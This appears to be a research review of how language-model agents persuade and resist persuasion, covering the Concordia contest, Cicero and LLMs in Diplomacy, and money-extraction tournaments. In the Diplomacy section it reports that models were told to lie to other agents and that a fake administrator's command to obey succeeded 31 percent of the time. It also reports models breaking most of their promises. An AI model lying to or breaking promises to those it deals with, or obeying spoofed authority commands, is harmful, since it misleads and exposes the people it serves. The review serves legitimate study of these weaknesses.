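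If the average agent would score 0.50 without the persuasion tag and *b* is −0.62, its expected score with the tag is 0.35, a fall of 15 percentage points. A second tag with an equal effect would lower the score to about 0.22. With the same *b*, an agent that would score 0.90 without the tag would fall only to about 0.83, so how many points a tag takes off depends on where the agent starts.

Smith and colleagues found that five tags each lowered the average agent's expected score by between 10 and 20 points: persuasion, convention following, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour, and coordination. Calculation is not on the list, which suggests that the agents mainly had trouble dealing with others rather than calculating. But persuasion is only one of five weak points of similar size, and an agent that also struggles to follow conventions and coordinate may lack something more general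 than persuasive skill. Haggling is the only family without the persuasion tag, so the tag may also reflect other things the remaining four share.

### Better and worse persuaders

Some agents did better than others in the persuasion scenarios, as they must have if the skill view is correct. If every agent had done equally badly, the problem could have been the scenarios.

The organisers entered a ready-made "rational agent" alongside the submissions as a baseline. Smith and colleagues compared each submission with it in a second regression, which adjusted for the difficulty of each scenario. Only five submissions were clearly better, and most of the others were about as good or significantly worse. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, an earlier account of the event, reports that 15 submissions finished ahead of the best ready-made agent. This matches the Elo table, where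 the rational agent ranks 16th of 26. The two counts are compatible if ten of those 15 leads were too small to distinguish from luck. The top submission's rating of 1588 was only 111 points above the rational agent's, which on the usual 400-point scale gives it an expected score of about 0.65 in a direct match.

After two months of work, only a fifth of the 25 teams had produced something clearly better than the default they were given. This is what one would expect if Gemma 2 lacked persuasive skill, since instructions can tell a model to consider what the other side wants but can't make it good at doing so.

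To see what set the best agents apart, the researchers used Measurement Layouts, a statistical method that estimates an agent's hidden abilities from how well it does on different tasks. For example, two agents might both score 0.5 at haggling, but in the labour and village scenarios one might drop to 0.25 and the other only to 0.45. The scenarios differ in their tags, and one possible explanation for the gap is that the second agent is more persuasive. With enough scenarios that combine the tags differently, the method can estimate how much of the gap to attribute to persuasion and how much to other abilities, such as discouraging antisocial behaviour.

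Smith and colleagues gave the method the tags associated with lower scores, the scenario's family, and whether the focal agent was a resident or a visitor. They estimated each agent's abilities from one part of the data and predicted its scores in the rest. They showed profiles only for agents whose predictions reached an *R*² of at least 0.35, which means roughly that the predictions had at least 35 percent less squared error than always guessing an average score.

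Among these agents, persuasion was the main ability that separated the top performers from the rational agent. The lowest scorers stood out for a different weakness, their poor ability to discourage antisocial behaviour.

This is the contest's best evidence for the skill view. The agents used the same model and faced the same scenarios, yet some scaffolds did better than others where the designers had expected persuasion to matter. If nothing could have persuaded the co-players, no scaffold should have had an advantage there.

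However, the profiles are only indirect evidence of persuasive skill. "Persuasion ability" refers to a pattern in the scores, and nobody checked it against how often an agent changed a co-player's mind. For some agents, every prediction method that Smith and colleagues tried did worse than guessing the agent's average score, so the tags explained nothing about them. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, predicted scores better than Measurement Layouts did, which suggests that scores also depended on combinations of circumstances that a list of separate abilities leaves out.

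### What went wrong in the conversations

To find out how agents failed, which the regression can't show, Smith and colleagues had a language model read each team's code, summarise the intended strategy, and judge whether the agent's behaviour in the logs matched it. The analysis also produced a short description of each agent's negotiating style and ratings from 1 to 5 on ten traits, such as fairness, empathy, aggressiveness and consistency.

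Some agents got distracted from the task, while others made selfish choices or abandoned their original goal. Smith and colleagues often attribute these failures to the limits of the underlying language model. Contestants had similar complaints. Among the twenty teams that answered a survey after the contest, the hardest problem was the language model's behaviour and reasoning. Agents often did not act in line with what they had said, and they struggled to work out others' intentions as a scenario changed. Teams tried to improve the model's reasoning by having it think step by step, or by having it answer several times and keeping the most consistent answer.

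Any of these failures could ruin an attempt to persuade. A persuader has to remember its aim, get some idea of what the recipient wants or fears, say something relevant to that, and then act as it promised. If an agent playing a worker calls for a strike and then goes to work, the strike loses a participant that day, and the other workers have good reason to ignore the agent the next day. The contest's labour scenarios ran over several days, long enough for agents to lose influence this way.

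In one haggling scenario from the published log excerpts, an agent that finished 13th, above the rational agent, played a merchant selling bruised apples. She told the buyer that she had paid two coins apiece for them and would therefore sell them for one and a half. When the buyer held out for one coin, she came down to one and a quarter. Her cost might have been a reason to ask for more than two coins, but not to accept less. If she was telling the truth, she was also telling the buyer that she would take a loss.

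In another haggling scenario, a merchant named Ivy tried to buy fruit. She told the seller that it was beautiful, that it would sell quickly in her town, and that she was eager to take it back to her customers. These arguments gave the seller reasons to hold out for a higher price. Ivy went home without a deal, though there may have been no price that suited both sides.

The language-model summaries of these conversations describe both merchants favourably, crediting the apple seller with adaptability, patience and cooperative intent, and Ivy with "strong interpersonal skills". Both merchants were polite and fluent and made concessions in small steps, as a good negotiator might, but they lacked a sense of how their remarks would look to the other side. Both examples come from the only family without a persuasion tag. Even so, each merchant was trying to change what the other side would accept,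 and a worker or a village elder could make the same mistake.

Smith and colleagues found that agents with higher trait ratings also tended to earn more. This fits the view that agents lack persuasive skill, but a model rated the traits from logs that often showed who had got a deal, so the outcomes may have influenced the ratings.

### What the better agents did

After the main test, the five leading submissions played against one another and the rational agent to decide the winner. Which of the leaders came out ahead depended partly on the stage of the contest and the method of ranking. Their makers' descriptions give some idea of what might help:

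| Agent | Result | What it does before it acts |
|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | Winner | Looks for common ground among the other agents while keeping its own expected profit in view |
| fluffyagent_v16 | Second | Builds a picture of the situation and the other agents from what it has seen, then reasons about it as a trusted adviser versed in game theory would |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | Third | Gives each possible action a loss score from 0 to 10 and picks the one with the smallest expected loss |
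| super_agent | Finalist | Considers each other agent's character and state of mind, then chooses words and actions with a fixed aversion to risk |
| MegaMind | Finalist | Picks whichever of several "expert" personalities seems best suited to the others' past behaviour |

None of these descriptions mentions eloquence. Four of the five agents start by working out something about the other characters, and most weigh up what they stand to gain or lose. The winner's approach would suit the strike well. An organiser who looks for common ground may notice that all five workers want the strike to succeed and that they need to discuss who should bear its cost, since that is what they disagree about.

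By contrast, one team came 14th in the main ranking with an agent built around the methods of Chris Voss, a former hostage negotiator, along with Elinor Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources and a system for tracking reputations. Gemma 2 may have been able to repeat a negotiator's techniques but not to use them at the right time.

These comparisons don't show which features helped, because the agents differed in many ways. Trying to think about others did not guarantee success, since an agent designed to infer their goals and beliefs came 10th. To test whether looking for common ground helped the winning agent, researchers would have to remove that step and run the agent again.

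Some of what looks like persuasive skill may be programming skill. In the survey, teams that rated themselves as experienced with open-source code finished much higher. The correlation between this experience and final rank, where 1 is best, was −0.95, and for general programming experience it was −0.81. More experience with language models went with a worse rank (+0.48), and knowledge of game theory made little difference. Teams that had tried other core ideas before settling on one had an average rank of 10.4, compared with 22.0 for those that hadn't. At most twenty teams answered, so these figures could easily be off. But if a bug in a scaffold's memory loses what a colleague said yesterday, the agent will seem unable to persuade him. Fourteen teams also said that a lack of computing power had held them back, which limited their testing.

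### How much rests on Gemma 2

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the language model sometimes failed to produce any meaningful output for the task, which limits what the contest can reveal about cooperation. An agent that produces nonsense can't persuade anyone, but it would also do poorly at most other tasks. The tags show that the agents' weakness was uneven, but not that it was specifically social. A small model might handle a simple exchange about apples but fail among several villagers with competing demands, whatever it was trying to do there.

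Several contestants also reported that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the held-out ones. Smith and colleagues think the teams may have tuned their agents too closely to the public scenarios, in which case the final scores understate what language models could manage. This partly supports the skill view, because an agent that persuades only in familiar settings lacks a general skill. But the lack may come from how the teams developed their agents, and building the scaffolds differently might have got more out of the same model.

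A natural test would be to rerun the 14 scenarios with the same scaffolds and a more capable model. If agents fail because they lack skill, the performance drop associated with the persuasion tag should shrink as the model improves. If they fail because of the incentives or the recipients, much of the drop should remain. Only the focal agent should get the new model, because smarter co-players might be easier or harder to persuade, and that effect couldn't be separated from the focal agent's improvement. Smith and colleagues have released the scenarios and the submitted agents, so others could run this test.

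Nobody appears to have published such a rerun. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026), a later study that uses Concordia to simulate laboratory experiments, still ran on Gemma 2. *The GLEE Competition*, from the IAB Workshop, describes a NeurIPS 2026 contest in which persuasion was one of three economic games. Those games differ from Concordia's, so an agent's ranking in them is weak evidence of whether it could now persuade three of Concordia's workers to strike.

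## The view that agents win by strategy and not by talk

If agents succeed by choosing good moves and good allies, a high score doesn't show that they are persuasive. The main evidence that agents win this way comes from Cicero, a program that kept winning a negotiation game even though people rarely followed its suggestions.

In Diplomacy, seven players each run a European power on the eve of the First World War. They compete for 34 supply centres, and anyone who holds 18 wins. Each turn, the players talk privately in pairs, then secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, and all the orders take effect at once. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province fails unless another unit supports it, and players can support one another's units. Any two players can therefore gain together at the expense of the rest, but nothing binds them to their promises, and each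 may do better by breaking them.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, which researchers at Meta built by combining a language model of 2.7 billion parameters with a separate planning program. The planner predicted each player's orders from the board and the conversations so far, then chose orders for Cicero and a helpful move for the player it was messaging. The language model, trained on messages from about 40,000 human games, wrote a message to fit those moves. Filters threw out messages that made no sense or would weaken Cicero's position. In 40 online games against people whom Meta had not told about it, Cicero averaged a score of 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its opponents.

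Those scores don't show how much the messages helped. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the same program. The results are now historical because they describe a 2022 system whose language model, unlike the model in a typical agent today, did not choose its own moves.

### Counting a changed order

To detect persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues needed to know what each recipient planned to do before the talking began. They asked people to enter their planned orders at the start of each turn, and they took Cicero's plans from its internal records. A second program, which they had trained on thousands of annotated Diplomacy messages, then translated the conversation into the moves that players suggested to one another. For a suggested order *a*,

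persuasion = 1 if *a* is in the recipient's final orders and was not in their initial orders, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose Germany has a fleet in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and plans to send it to the North Sea. England writes that Germany could take St Petersburg from Russia if the fleet were in Sweden, and offers to support the move there. Germany then orders the fleet to Sweden, which was not in its first plan, so England scores 1. If Germany had already planned to enter Sweden, England would score 0, because Germany needed no persuading. England would also score 0 if Germany agreed and then attacked it in Norway, which the researchers count separately as a broken commitment.

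This measure, like other before-and-after measures, would credit England even if Germany had moved to Sweden because of something Russia wrote. It also works one order at a time, so it misses a player who persuades another to form a lasting alliance without naming a move.

### Cicero against itself

In the first test, Cicero played all seven powers in 180 games, with no human players. In each game, three powers could send messages and the other four stayed silent. The three used ordinary English in 60 games. In another 60, only their messages about game actions got through. In the last 60, the researchers replaced every message with a random one from an old game, matched to the same powers and year.

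The best language condition, which was restricted to game actions, yielded about 0.2 more supply centres than random messages (95 percent interval −0.5 to 0.9). Neither form of meaningful communication differed significantly from random messages. Playing France instead of Russia yielded 2.8 more centres (interval 2.0 to 3.6).

Jonathan May, one of the researchers, concluded in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero is good because it has seen a great deal of Diplomacy and "knows what moves to make". The self-play games only partly support this. In those games, a power's starting position mattered much more than what it said, but a starting position isn't a strategy. To measure the value of strategy, the researchers would have had to weaken Cicero's planner and leave its messages unchanged.

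The games also don't rule out that talk had some effect. A gain of 0.9 centres, the top of the interval, would be nearly a fifth of the average holding, since seven powers share 34 centres, or about 4.9 each. Seven copies of one planner also have unusually little to tell one another, because each can already predict fairly well what the others will do. People are harder to predict, so a message to or from a person could matter more.

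### Cicero against people

Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games in which two to four people played and Cicero took the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of them. Copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had had an equal chance. Cicero also finished with more supply centres than people did when playing the same power, averaging 6.0 across the seven powers compared with 3.3 for people.

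People and Cicero both tried to persuade in about 8 percent of their messages. The success rates of those attempts were:

| Persuader | Human recipient | Cicero as recipient | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.1% | 8.6% | 12.5 points |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% | 3.9 points |
| Difference | 10.2 points | 1.6 points | |

When the recipient was human, people's attempts at persuasion succeeded almost twice as often as Cicero's, which is the study's main evidence that Cicero won without being especially persuasive. Combining the 8 percent figure with the number of messages gives roughly 180 attempts by people, of which 38 succeeded, and 560 by Cicero, of which 61 succeeded. Cicero therefore changed more human orders in total, but it needed about three times as many messages. If the attempts were independent, chance alone would rarely produce such a gap in success rates. They weren't fully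 independent, because they came from only 24 games and each player made many of them.

The recipient mattered even more than the persuader. On average, human persuaders succeeded 5.9 percentage points more often than Cicero, and human recipients were persuaded 8.2 points more often than Cicero. These averages hide how much more often people persuaded each other than the other three pairs did, and that whatever helped them do so was of little use against Cicero. People persuaded each other 21.1 percent of the time, compared with the 12.5 percent expected if the two effects simply added up.

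### Does the gap show a lack of persuasiveness?

People may have resisted Cicero because they could tell it was a program. The researchers had told them that a program was playing and asked them to guess which powers it controlled. On a scale where 1 is perfect identification, their guesses scored 0.58 after the first turn of moves and 0.81 by the end of the game. Players marked 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1 percent of messages from other people. Yet the researchers' detector found broken commitments in only 0.76 percent of Cicero's messages to people, about half the rate in messages between people. About half of the detector's flags were wrong, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no evidence that the extra suspicion was justified.

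Some of the 10.2-point gap may therefore reflect who the persuader was rather than what it said. The few people at a table full of bots may also have wanted to work together, which would make it easier for them to persuade one another. Labelling Cicero's messages as a person's, and a person's as Cicero's, would help separate these effects from skill. The 2022 league games hid Cicero's identity, but Meta did not record what its opponents had planned before they talked.

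The researchers recorded plans differently for people and for Cicero, which makes it hard to compare the two as recipients. People had to type in orders before the talking started, so they might enter a placeholder or feel committed to whatever they typed. Cicero's planner revised its plan every time Cicero sent or received a message, so its orders could change for many reasons. The 10.2-point gap is more trustworthy than the 12.5-point one because it compares people and Cicero as persuaders of human recipients, whose plans the researchers recorded in the same way. The money-request games that Sadab and colleagues ran are a better test of how much depends on the recipient.

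Errors in detecting persuasion probably don't explain the gap either. When the researchers checked a sample of about 4,800 messages, 81 percent of the cases the program flagged as persuasion were genuine (its precision), and it found 72 percent of the genuine cases (its recall). If those figures held equally for every pair, the true success rates with human recipients would be about 23.7 percent for people and 12.3 percent for Cicero, still almost two to one. The errors might not be equal, because the program looks back only one message and can miss an agreement that two players reach over a long discussion. If people settle more of their plans this way than Cicero does, the program understates their advantage.

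Cicero's design creates a more serious difficulty. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that the planner considered only moves the recipient was already likely to make, and chose the one that was best for Cicero. Many of Cicero's suggestions would therefore have matched what the recipient already planned, and the formula gives those a 0. If the researchers counted them as attempts, Cicero's success rate would fall even though the recipient did what it asked. A human player who asks for something unexpected has more chance to score. Asking only for likely moves is sensible in a game because it wastes little effort, but the measure can make it look like weak persuasion.

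### Can talk be separated from strategy?

A good plan can itself be a persuasive argument. Bakhtin and colleagues describe a test game in which Cicero, playing France, wanted to keep Tunis. Turkey, played by one of the researchers, wanted it too. Cicero pointed out that Turkey could take Serbia and Rome instead, and Turkey replied that this was impossible. Cicero then listed the moves that would capture Rome, and Turkey gave way. The reply worked because the moves made sense, and a fluent speaker who didn't understand the board could not have written it.

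In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) tested Cicero's moves and messages separately by having it advise 41 players in twelve games. Each turn, the software randomly gave each player suggested moves, suggested messages, both, or nothing. Players who got only suggested moves gained slightly more supply centres, while those who got only suggested messages did slightly worse. Players who got both did best.

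The first two results fit the view that Cicero's strength came from its moves. The third suggests that its words had some value when they came with a plan. The effects were small, though. Going without advice was associated with a loss of about 0.05 centres per turn. People also accepted little of the advice. Complete beginners took 32.6 percent of the suggested moves and 6.3 percent of the suggested messages, while experienced players took 6.4 percent of the moves and 3.4 percent of the messages. Some players reworded a suggested message before sending it, so the message figures understate how much they used Cicero's words.

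Records of human games suggest that talk matters in Diplomacy, which makes Cicero's weakness at persuasion relevant. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, had a judge model label eight tactics in messages from about 4,000 games between people. Players who used any of these tactics more tended to gain more supply centres that game year. The correlations ranged from 0.13 for sharing personal thoughts to 0.24 for discussing specific moves, with building rapport at 0.20. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in gains.

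Winners also used more of these tactics than losers with the same number of centres, so the pattern is less likely to arise only because powerful players have more to talk about. But a player with a promising position may attract more partners and so talk more, which means the correlations don't show that the tactics caused the gains. They do fit the common opinion among players that a human needs to negotiate well to win. Cicero may have been an exception because its planning was good enough to make up for weak persuasion.

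### General language models at the same board

Since 2025, researchers have had general-purpose language models play Diplomacy without special training. The same model writes the messages and chooses the moves, whereas Cicero divided these tasks between separate components.

*SPIN-Bench* (2025) compares how several models did in a four-player version of the game with and without negotiation. A judge model also read messages from separate six-player games and recorded how often other players accepted each model's proposals:

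| Model | Centres without negotiation | Centres with negotiation | Proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 | 10 | 67% |
| o1-preview | 15 | 11 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 17 | 37% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 7 | 8 | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 16 | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 5 | 41% |

The model whose proposals other players accepted most often also had the largest drop in centre count when negotiation was allowed. *SPIN-Bench* attributes such losses to the strain of negotiating, which may disrupt a model's planning. But negotiation also lets the other players coordinate against whoever is ahead, which could explain the losses too. The centre counts come without margins of error, so some of the changes may be due to luck. Still, they are a reason not to treat acceptance as success, since a player can accept a proposal and then submit different orders, or the proposal may have been worth little.

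Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, found a similar pattern with two stronger models. Each played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Without messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points on a score that combines survival, supply centres and speed of victory. With messages, its lead fell to 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that o3's good relations with other players made it reluctant to take their territory. Judging from the reported p-values, though, the fall in o3's lead could also be chance.

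Changing the instructions about moves had a much clearer effect. Models often ordered their units to stay put, so Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions to demand attacks. With the most aggressive version, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France, up from three of ten, and nearly doubled its supply centres. This is better evidence that strategy matters than the Cicero self-play games are, because the researchers deliberately changed how an agent played. They did not try a comparable change to how it talked, so the result doesn't show that better messages would have achieved less.

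The same researchers tested persuasion by replaying a single turn in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy. They told the model playing Turkey to improve relations with them by a particular method, such as reasoning, apologising or lying, and repeated each test 20 times. Mistral-Small, another small model, played all the recipients. Appeals to reason, fairness and empathy rarely worked. Lies succeeded 11 percent of the time, and a fake administrator's command to obey succeeded 31 percent.

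An attempt succeeded in this test if the recipient changed Turkey's label from "Enemy" to anything friendlier, even if its orders stayed the same. Labels may affect later orders, because each agent sees them when it chooses its moves. But these models often don't do what they say, so a recipient that calls Turkey a friend might well attack it in the same turn. In separate games, where a judge model compared promises with the orders that followed, the four models tested broke between 66 and 76 percent of their promises to support another player's unit.

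If talk changes what players do, a good reader should predict their orders better after seeing their messages. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, tested this on games between people by giving models the messages that one player had sent and received that turn. GPT-6 Sol correctly predicted 31.8 percent of other players' orders without the messages and 32.9 percent with them. A small model trained on such games improved from 47.0 to 47.9 percent, and GPT-6 Luna did not improve.

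There were no messages to read in 44 percent of the cases, so the gain in the rest could have been about two points. Each player also saw only their own conversations, not the plans the others were making among themselves. The result could mean that talk rarely changes orders, or that these models cannot tell which promises players will keep. An agent that cannot tell would find it hard to persuade anyone, because it would not know what the recipient would do without its message.

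The Cicero study compared a recipient's orders before and after a message, but none of these experiments with general models does so. Duffy and colleagues' replay method could provide a better comparison by having a recipient choose its orders many times with a message and many times without it. Repeating one turn 120 times costs less than $10.

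## The view that the recipient decides the outcome

In the Diplomacy games between people and Cicero, the success of a suggestion depended more on who received it than on who made it. If that is generally true, a skilled agent can have a poor record as a persuader because it met recipients who would have refused anyone. Two 2026 tournaments of money-request games test the idea more directly, because every agent played both persuader and recipient against every other agent.

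### A hundred dollars to keep

Sakhawat and Sadab call their version the Adversarial Resource Extraction Game. The recipient has just won $100 and is supposed to keep it. The persuader plays a friendly salesperson or fundraiser who meets the recipient face to face. It may not threaten, pressure or deceive, and it cannot see how much money the recipient has left. Each side sends up to ten messages. Conditional offers and promises to pay later do not count as gifts.

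In the tournament that Sakhawat and Sadab reported in February 2026, eight models played 280 games, and each model met each of the others five times in each role. Every model ended with a higher rating for resisting than for persuading, by 216 points on average. This gap mostly reflects how little money moved, rather than the models' abilities. All ratings started at 1500, which gave persuaders an expected share of half the money. They got about a fifth, so the ratings moved apart until the average gap gave an expected share of about 22 percent, close to the actual result. If the instructions had asked recipients to be generous, the gap might have reversed without any change in the models.

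Comparisons between models are more informative. DeepSeek V3.2, the most successful persuader, got 65 percent of the money from Mixtral 8×7B but only 9 percent from GPT-5.2. Every persuader averaged at most 10 percent against GPT-5.2 and at least 24 percent against Mixtral. Averaged across all opponents, recipients gave away 4 to 37 percent, while persuaders raised 11 to 28 percent. The variance of the recipients' averages was about three times that of the persuaders'.

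Sakhawat and Sadab found no significant correlation between how well models persuaded and how well they resisted persuasion (a rank correlation of 0.33, *p* = 0.42). With only eight models, a correlation had to exceed about 0.7 to be significant, so a moderate link is still possible. Sadab and colleagues' larger October tournament, with fifteen agents, found a correlation of only 0.14 between win rates in the two roles. In contrast, *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) found that among small models, the best persuaders, such as Mistral and Phi-3, were also among the easiest to persuade. None of these results suggests that a good persuader will also be good at resisting.

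### Separating the two sides

If a recipient gives away $60 in a single game, we can't tell whether the persuader was good or the recipient was easy to persuade. A round robin helps separate the two because every persuader meets the same recipients. Suppose persuader A raises $10 from a tight-fisted recipient and $60 from a generous one, while persuader B raises $15 and $65. Changing the persuader moves the result by $5, and changing the recipient moves it by $50. If B had instead raised $15 and $40, B would have done better than A with the tight-fisted recipient and worse with the generous one. The results would then depend partly on the matchup, meaning the particular pairing of persuader and recipient.

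Sadab and colleagues applied the same reasoning to all fifteen agents, which played each ordered pairing four or six times. In outline, their model is

share given = average + recipient effect + persuader effect + matchup effect + remaining variation

The analysis also included a small term for the kind of appeal. The recipient explained 47 percent of the variance, the persuader 2 percent and the matchup 3 percent. Nearly all the rest came from differences between games played by the same two agents. The recipient's identity therefore mattered about as much as those differences, so "decides" is a strong word for it even in this tournament.

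Variance also makes the contrast between the two sides look larger than it is in money, because it squares differences. In the example with A and B, the recipients differ by ten times as much as the persuaders do, but they account for a hundred times as much variance. In the tournament, the standard deviation, which is the square root of variance, was about five times as large for recipients as for persuaders. A recipient one standard deviation more generous than average gave away roughly $22 more per game. A persuader one standard deviation better than average raised roughly $4.50 more, which is about a fifth of the $21 or so raised in an average game.

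A few unusual agents widened the gap. Three recipients, Grok 4.1 Fast, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2, never gave away as much as half of the money in any game. At the other end were two agents that the researchers had trained on persuasive dialogues, which gave money away unusually easily. Sadab and colleagues repeated the calculation without them:

| Agents included | Games | Variance from recipient | Variance from persuader |
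|---|---|---|---|
| All fifteen | 1,049 | 46.7% | 2.1% |
| Without the three recipients that never lost | 839 | 41.4% | 3.1% |
| Without the two specially trained agents | 779 | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| Without either group | 599 | 22.3% | 4.3% |

The third row is probably the best guide to ordinary models, because anyone could use Grok 4, while the two specially trained agents existed only for this study. In the last row, the recipient's share is 5.2 times the persuader's, with a 95 percent interval from 1.4 to 8.9, so the recipient still mattered more, though perhaps not by much. The intervals also don't account for the choice of agents, so a different fifteen agents could give a different split.

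A small persuader share can mean that persuasion hardly works, or that the persuaders were similar. They all had nearly the same instructions, and they described their approach as gratitude or rapport in 35.5 percent of turns, as emotional appeal in 17.1 percent and as logical argument in 0.6 percent. A recipient that refuses fifteen similar fundraisers might still give to one who tries another approach. The calculation covers only the persuaders who took part, so it can't show what the best possible persuader would achieve.

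### Rewriting the appeal

Sadab and colleagues varied what the persuaders asked for to see whether different messages would get different results. In half the games, the persuader raised money for one identifiable person, and in the other half for a group in a humanitarian crisis. Some research on charitable giving suggests that people give more to a single named victim, though other studies dispute this. The contrast served mainly to make persuaders write differently, and they named someone in 80 percent of turns when they spoke for one person, compared with 44 percent for a group.

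Persuaders raised 19.8 percent of the money for individuals and 22.0 percent for groups, a small difference that chance could explain. A study can miss a real difference because it is too small, so the researchers also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects above a chosen size. They ruled out an effect of more than 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, or about $6.50 per game. That bound is fairly loose, since the average game raises $21. But the predicted advantage of a single victim could be worth only about $1.10 per game at most, at the usual level of confidence.

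Technical faults probably contributed to the small advantage for groups. Calls to one persuader, Qwen3-8B, failed in all 35 of its games on behalf of an individual, which were counted as raising nothing. Without those games, the difference between the two appeals almost disappears.

This test covers only one change of message, and other changes might matter more. Among games with the same persuader and recipient, those in which the persuader named a dollar amount, expressed gratitude or varied its declared strategy ended with larger gifts. However, a recipient that starts giving also keeps the conversation going, which gives the persuader more chances to thank it and ask again, so some of these correlations arise because giving affects the messages.

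The same problem affects another claim in the February study. Sakhawat and Sadab report that persuaders who used "incremental strategies" raised 61.4 percent of the money, compared with 22.2 percent for those who made a single request. But they classified a strategy as incremental if the recipient made three or more separate gifts, so generous recipients would produce the pattern even if every persuader used the same strategy. To test the strategy itself, researchers would have to assign some persuaders to ask for small sums in stages and others to ask once.

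### The first reply

Most of the difference between recipients in the October tournament appears in their first replies. Sadab and colleagues found that agents that gave nothing in their first reply more often tended to lose less over the whole game (rank correlation −0.73). Part of this correlation is automatic, because money given in the first reply counts towards the total loss. Estimating first-reply refusal from half of an agent's games and losses from the other half gave a similar correlation, −0.75. This rules out luck in particular games as the explanation, but first gifts still count towards total losses in both halves.

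Refusing opening requests was unevenly related to how much recipients gave away. Every recipient that refused at least three quarters of opening requests gave away less than 13 percent overall. But Gemini 2.5 Flash refused only 27 percent and gave away just 10.8 percent, because its first gifts were small, averaging $4.53. In general, recipients were much more likely to go on to give everything if their first gift was large. They did so in 4 percent of games when the first gift was $5 or less, 80 percent when it was between $25 and $50, and 95 percent when it was above $50.

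The timing of the first gift mattered less than its size. Recipients who gave something in their first reply ended up giving 38.5 percent on average, compared with 41.6 percent for those who started giving later. Gifts also came early in the February study, with 57.5 percent in the first three turns. Long conversations did not usually wear recipients down in either tournament.

This suggests a short test for anyone who plans to let an agent control money. Twenty opening requests per agent were enough to rank the fifteen recipients almost as well as a much larger sample did. But Sadab and colleagues took those requests from the tournament itself, and have not tried the test with a fixed set from outside it.

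### Saying no and asking for proof

The two tournaments' results on refusal appear to conflict. In October, recipients that refused the opening request lost less. In February, Sakhawat and Sadab found that explicit refusals, such as "no" or "I will not", correlated slightly negatively with successful resistance (−0.135), while asking for proof or credentials correlated positively (+0.377).

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies define "refusal". The October study counts any first reply that gives no money as a refusal. If a recipient answers an appeal by asking for the charity's registration number, that reply is a refusal in the October study but a request for proof in the February one. Both results are compatible with the idea that a recipient does well to give nothing at first and ask questions.

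The studies also differ in what they compare. Sadab and colleagues compare agents by how often they refuse at the start, while Sakhawat and Sadab compare games by the wording of the replies. A recipient that gives $20 and then says "no" to every further request adds explicit refusals to a game that counts as a partial failure. Recipients under heavier pressure may also have to refuse more often. In any case, a correlation of −0.135 is poor evidence that saying no does harm, because it accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation between games.

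Sadab and colleagues have released their transcripts, so someone could make a better comparison by taking the first replies that give nothing, separating flat refusals from requests for proof, and seeing which recipients lose less afterwards. The more suspicious agents might still prefer one kind of reply, so the strongest test would assign the wording of the first reply at random.

### Training the recipient and the persuader

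If recipients differ because of their training, changing the training should change the outcome. Sadab and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B (continued its training) on 8,000 persuasive dialogues about subjects such as charity, health and finance. The model always learned the persuader's part, so its training included almost no examples of turning down a request.

When the fine-tuned model later played the recipient, it gave away 83.5 percent of its money, compared with 12.4 percent for the original model with the same opponents and instructions. It gave something in its first reply in 71 percent of games, up from 14 percent. The training had not shown it how to behave as a recipient. A company that trains a fundraising assistant this way could make it dangerously easy to take money from, and might not notice if it tests only how well the assistant raises money.

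The training seems to have done little to improve persuasion, the skill it was meant to teach. As a persuader, the fine-tuned model raised 19.8 percent of the money, while the original raised 9.1 percent. But failed calls had spoiled half of the original's games as persuader, and it raised about 18 percent in the rest. The fine-tuned model was, however, a much worse recipient than the original.

It is less clear which feature of the training caused the damage. The researchers blame the lack of refusals, but they did not train a second model on similar dialogues with refusals added. The training might also have made the model worse at following instructions in general, including the one to keep the money. The original model ran through a commercial service while the fine-tuned version ran locally in compressed form, but this difference seems unlikely to explain such a large change.

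The second experiment used distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the recorded behaviour of stronger ones. Sadab and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 842 replies by Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok 4, all from games in which the Grok models kept every dollar. Qwen3-4B's losses as a recipient fell from 94.8 to 1.0 percent, and it then kept the full $100 in 98 percent of its games.

They also trained the same small model as a persuader, using 595 messages from games in which two DeepSeek models had raised money. Against two other small models, its takings rose from 43.6 to 68.0 percent, a gain of 24.4 points (95 percent interval 8.9 to 39.8). In an earlier, smaller run with a different pair of opponents, the gain was 15.4 points and could have been due to chance. Together, the runs suggest that skill matters when recipients are willing to give but don't give to everyone.

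The researchers then had the original and distilled versions play one another. The table gives the share of the money that the persuader raised:

| | Original recipient | Distilled recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Original persuader | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Distilled persuader | 99.0% | 2.1% |

Training the recipient changed the outcome far more than training the persuader did. But the original recipient already gave away almost everything, so a better persuader could gain at most 9.4 points, and the distilled recipient gave away almost nothing to any persuader. Persuasive skill therefore had little room to affect the outcome with either recipient, unlike with the two small models in the earlier comparison. The table is good evidence that a recipient can learn to refuse almost every request, but it doesn't show how much persuasive skill matters in general.

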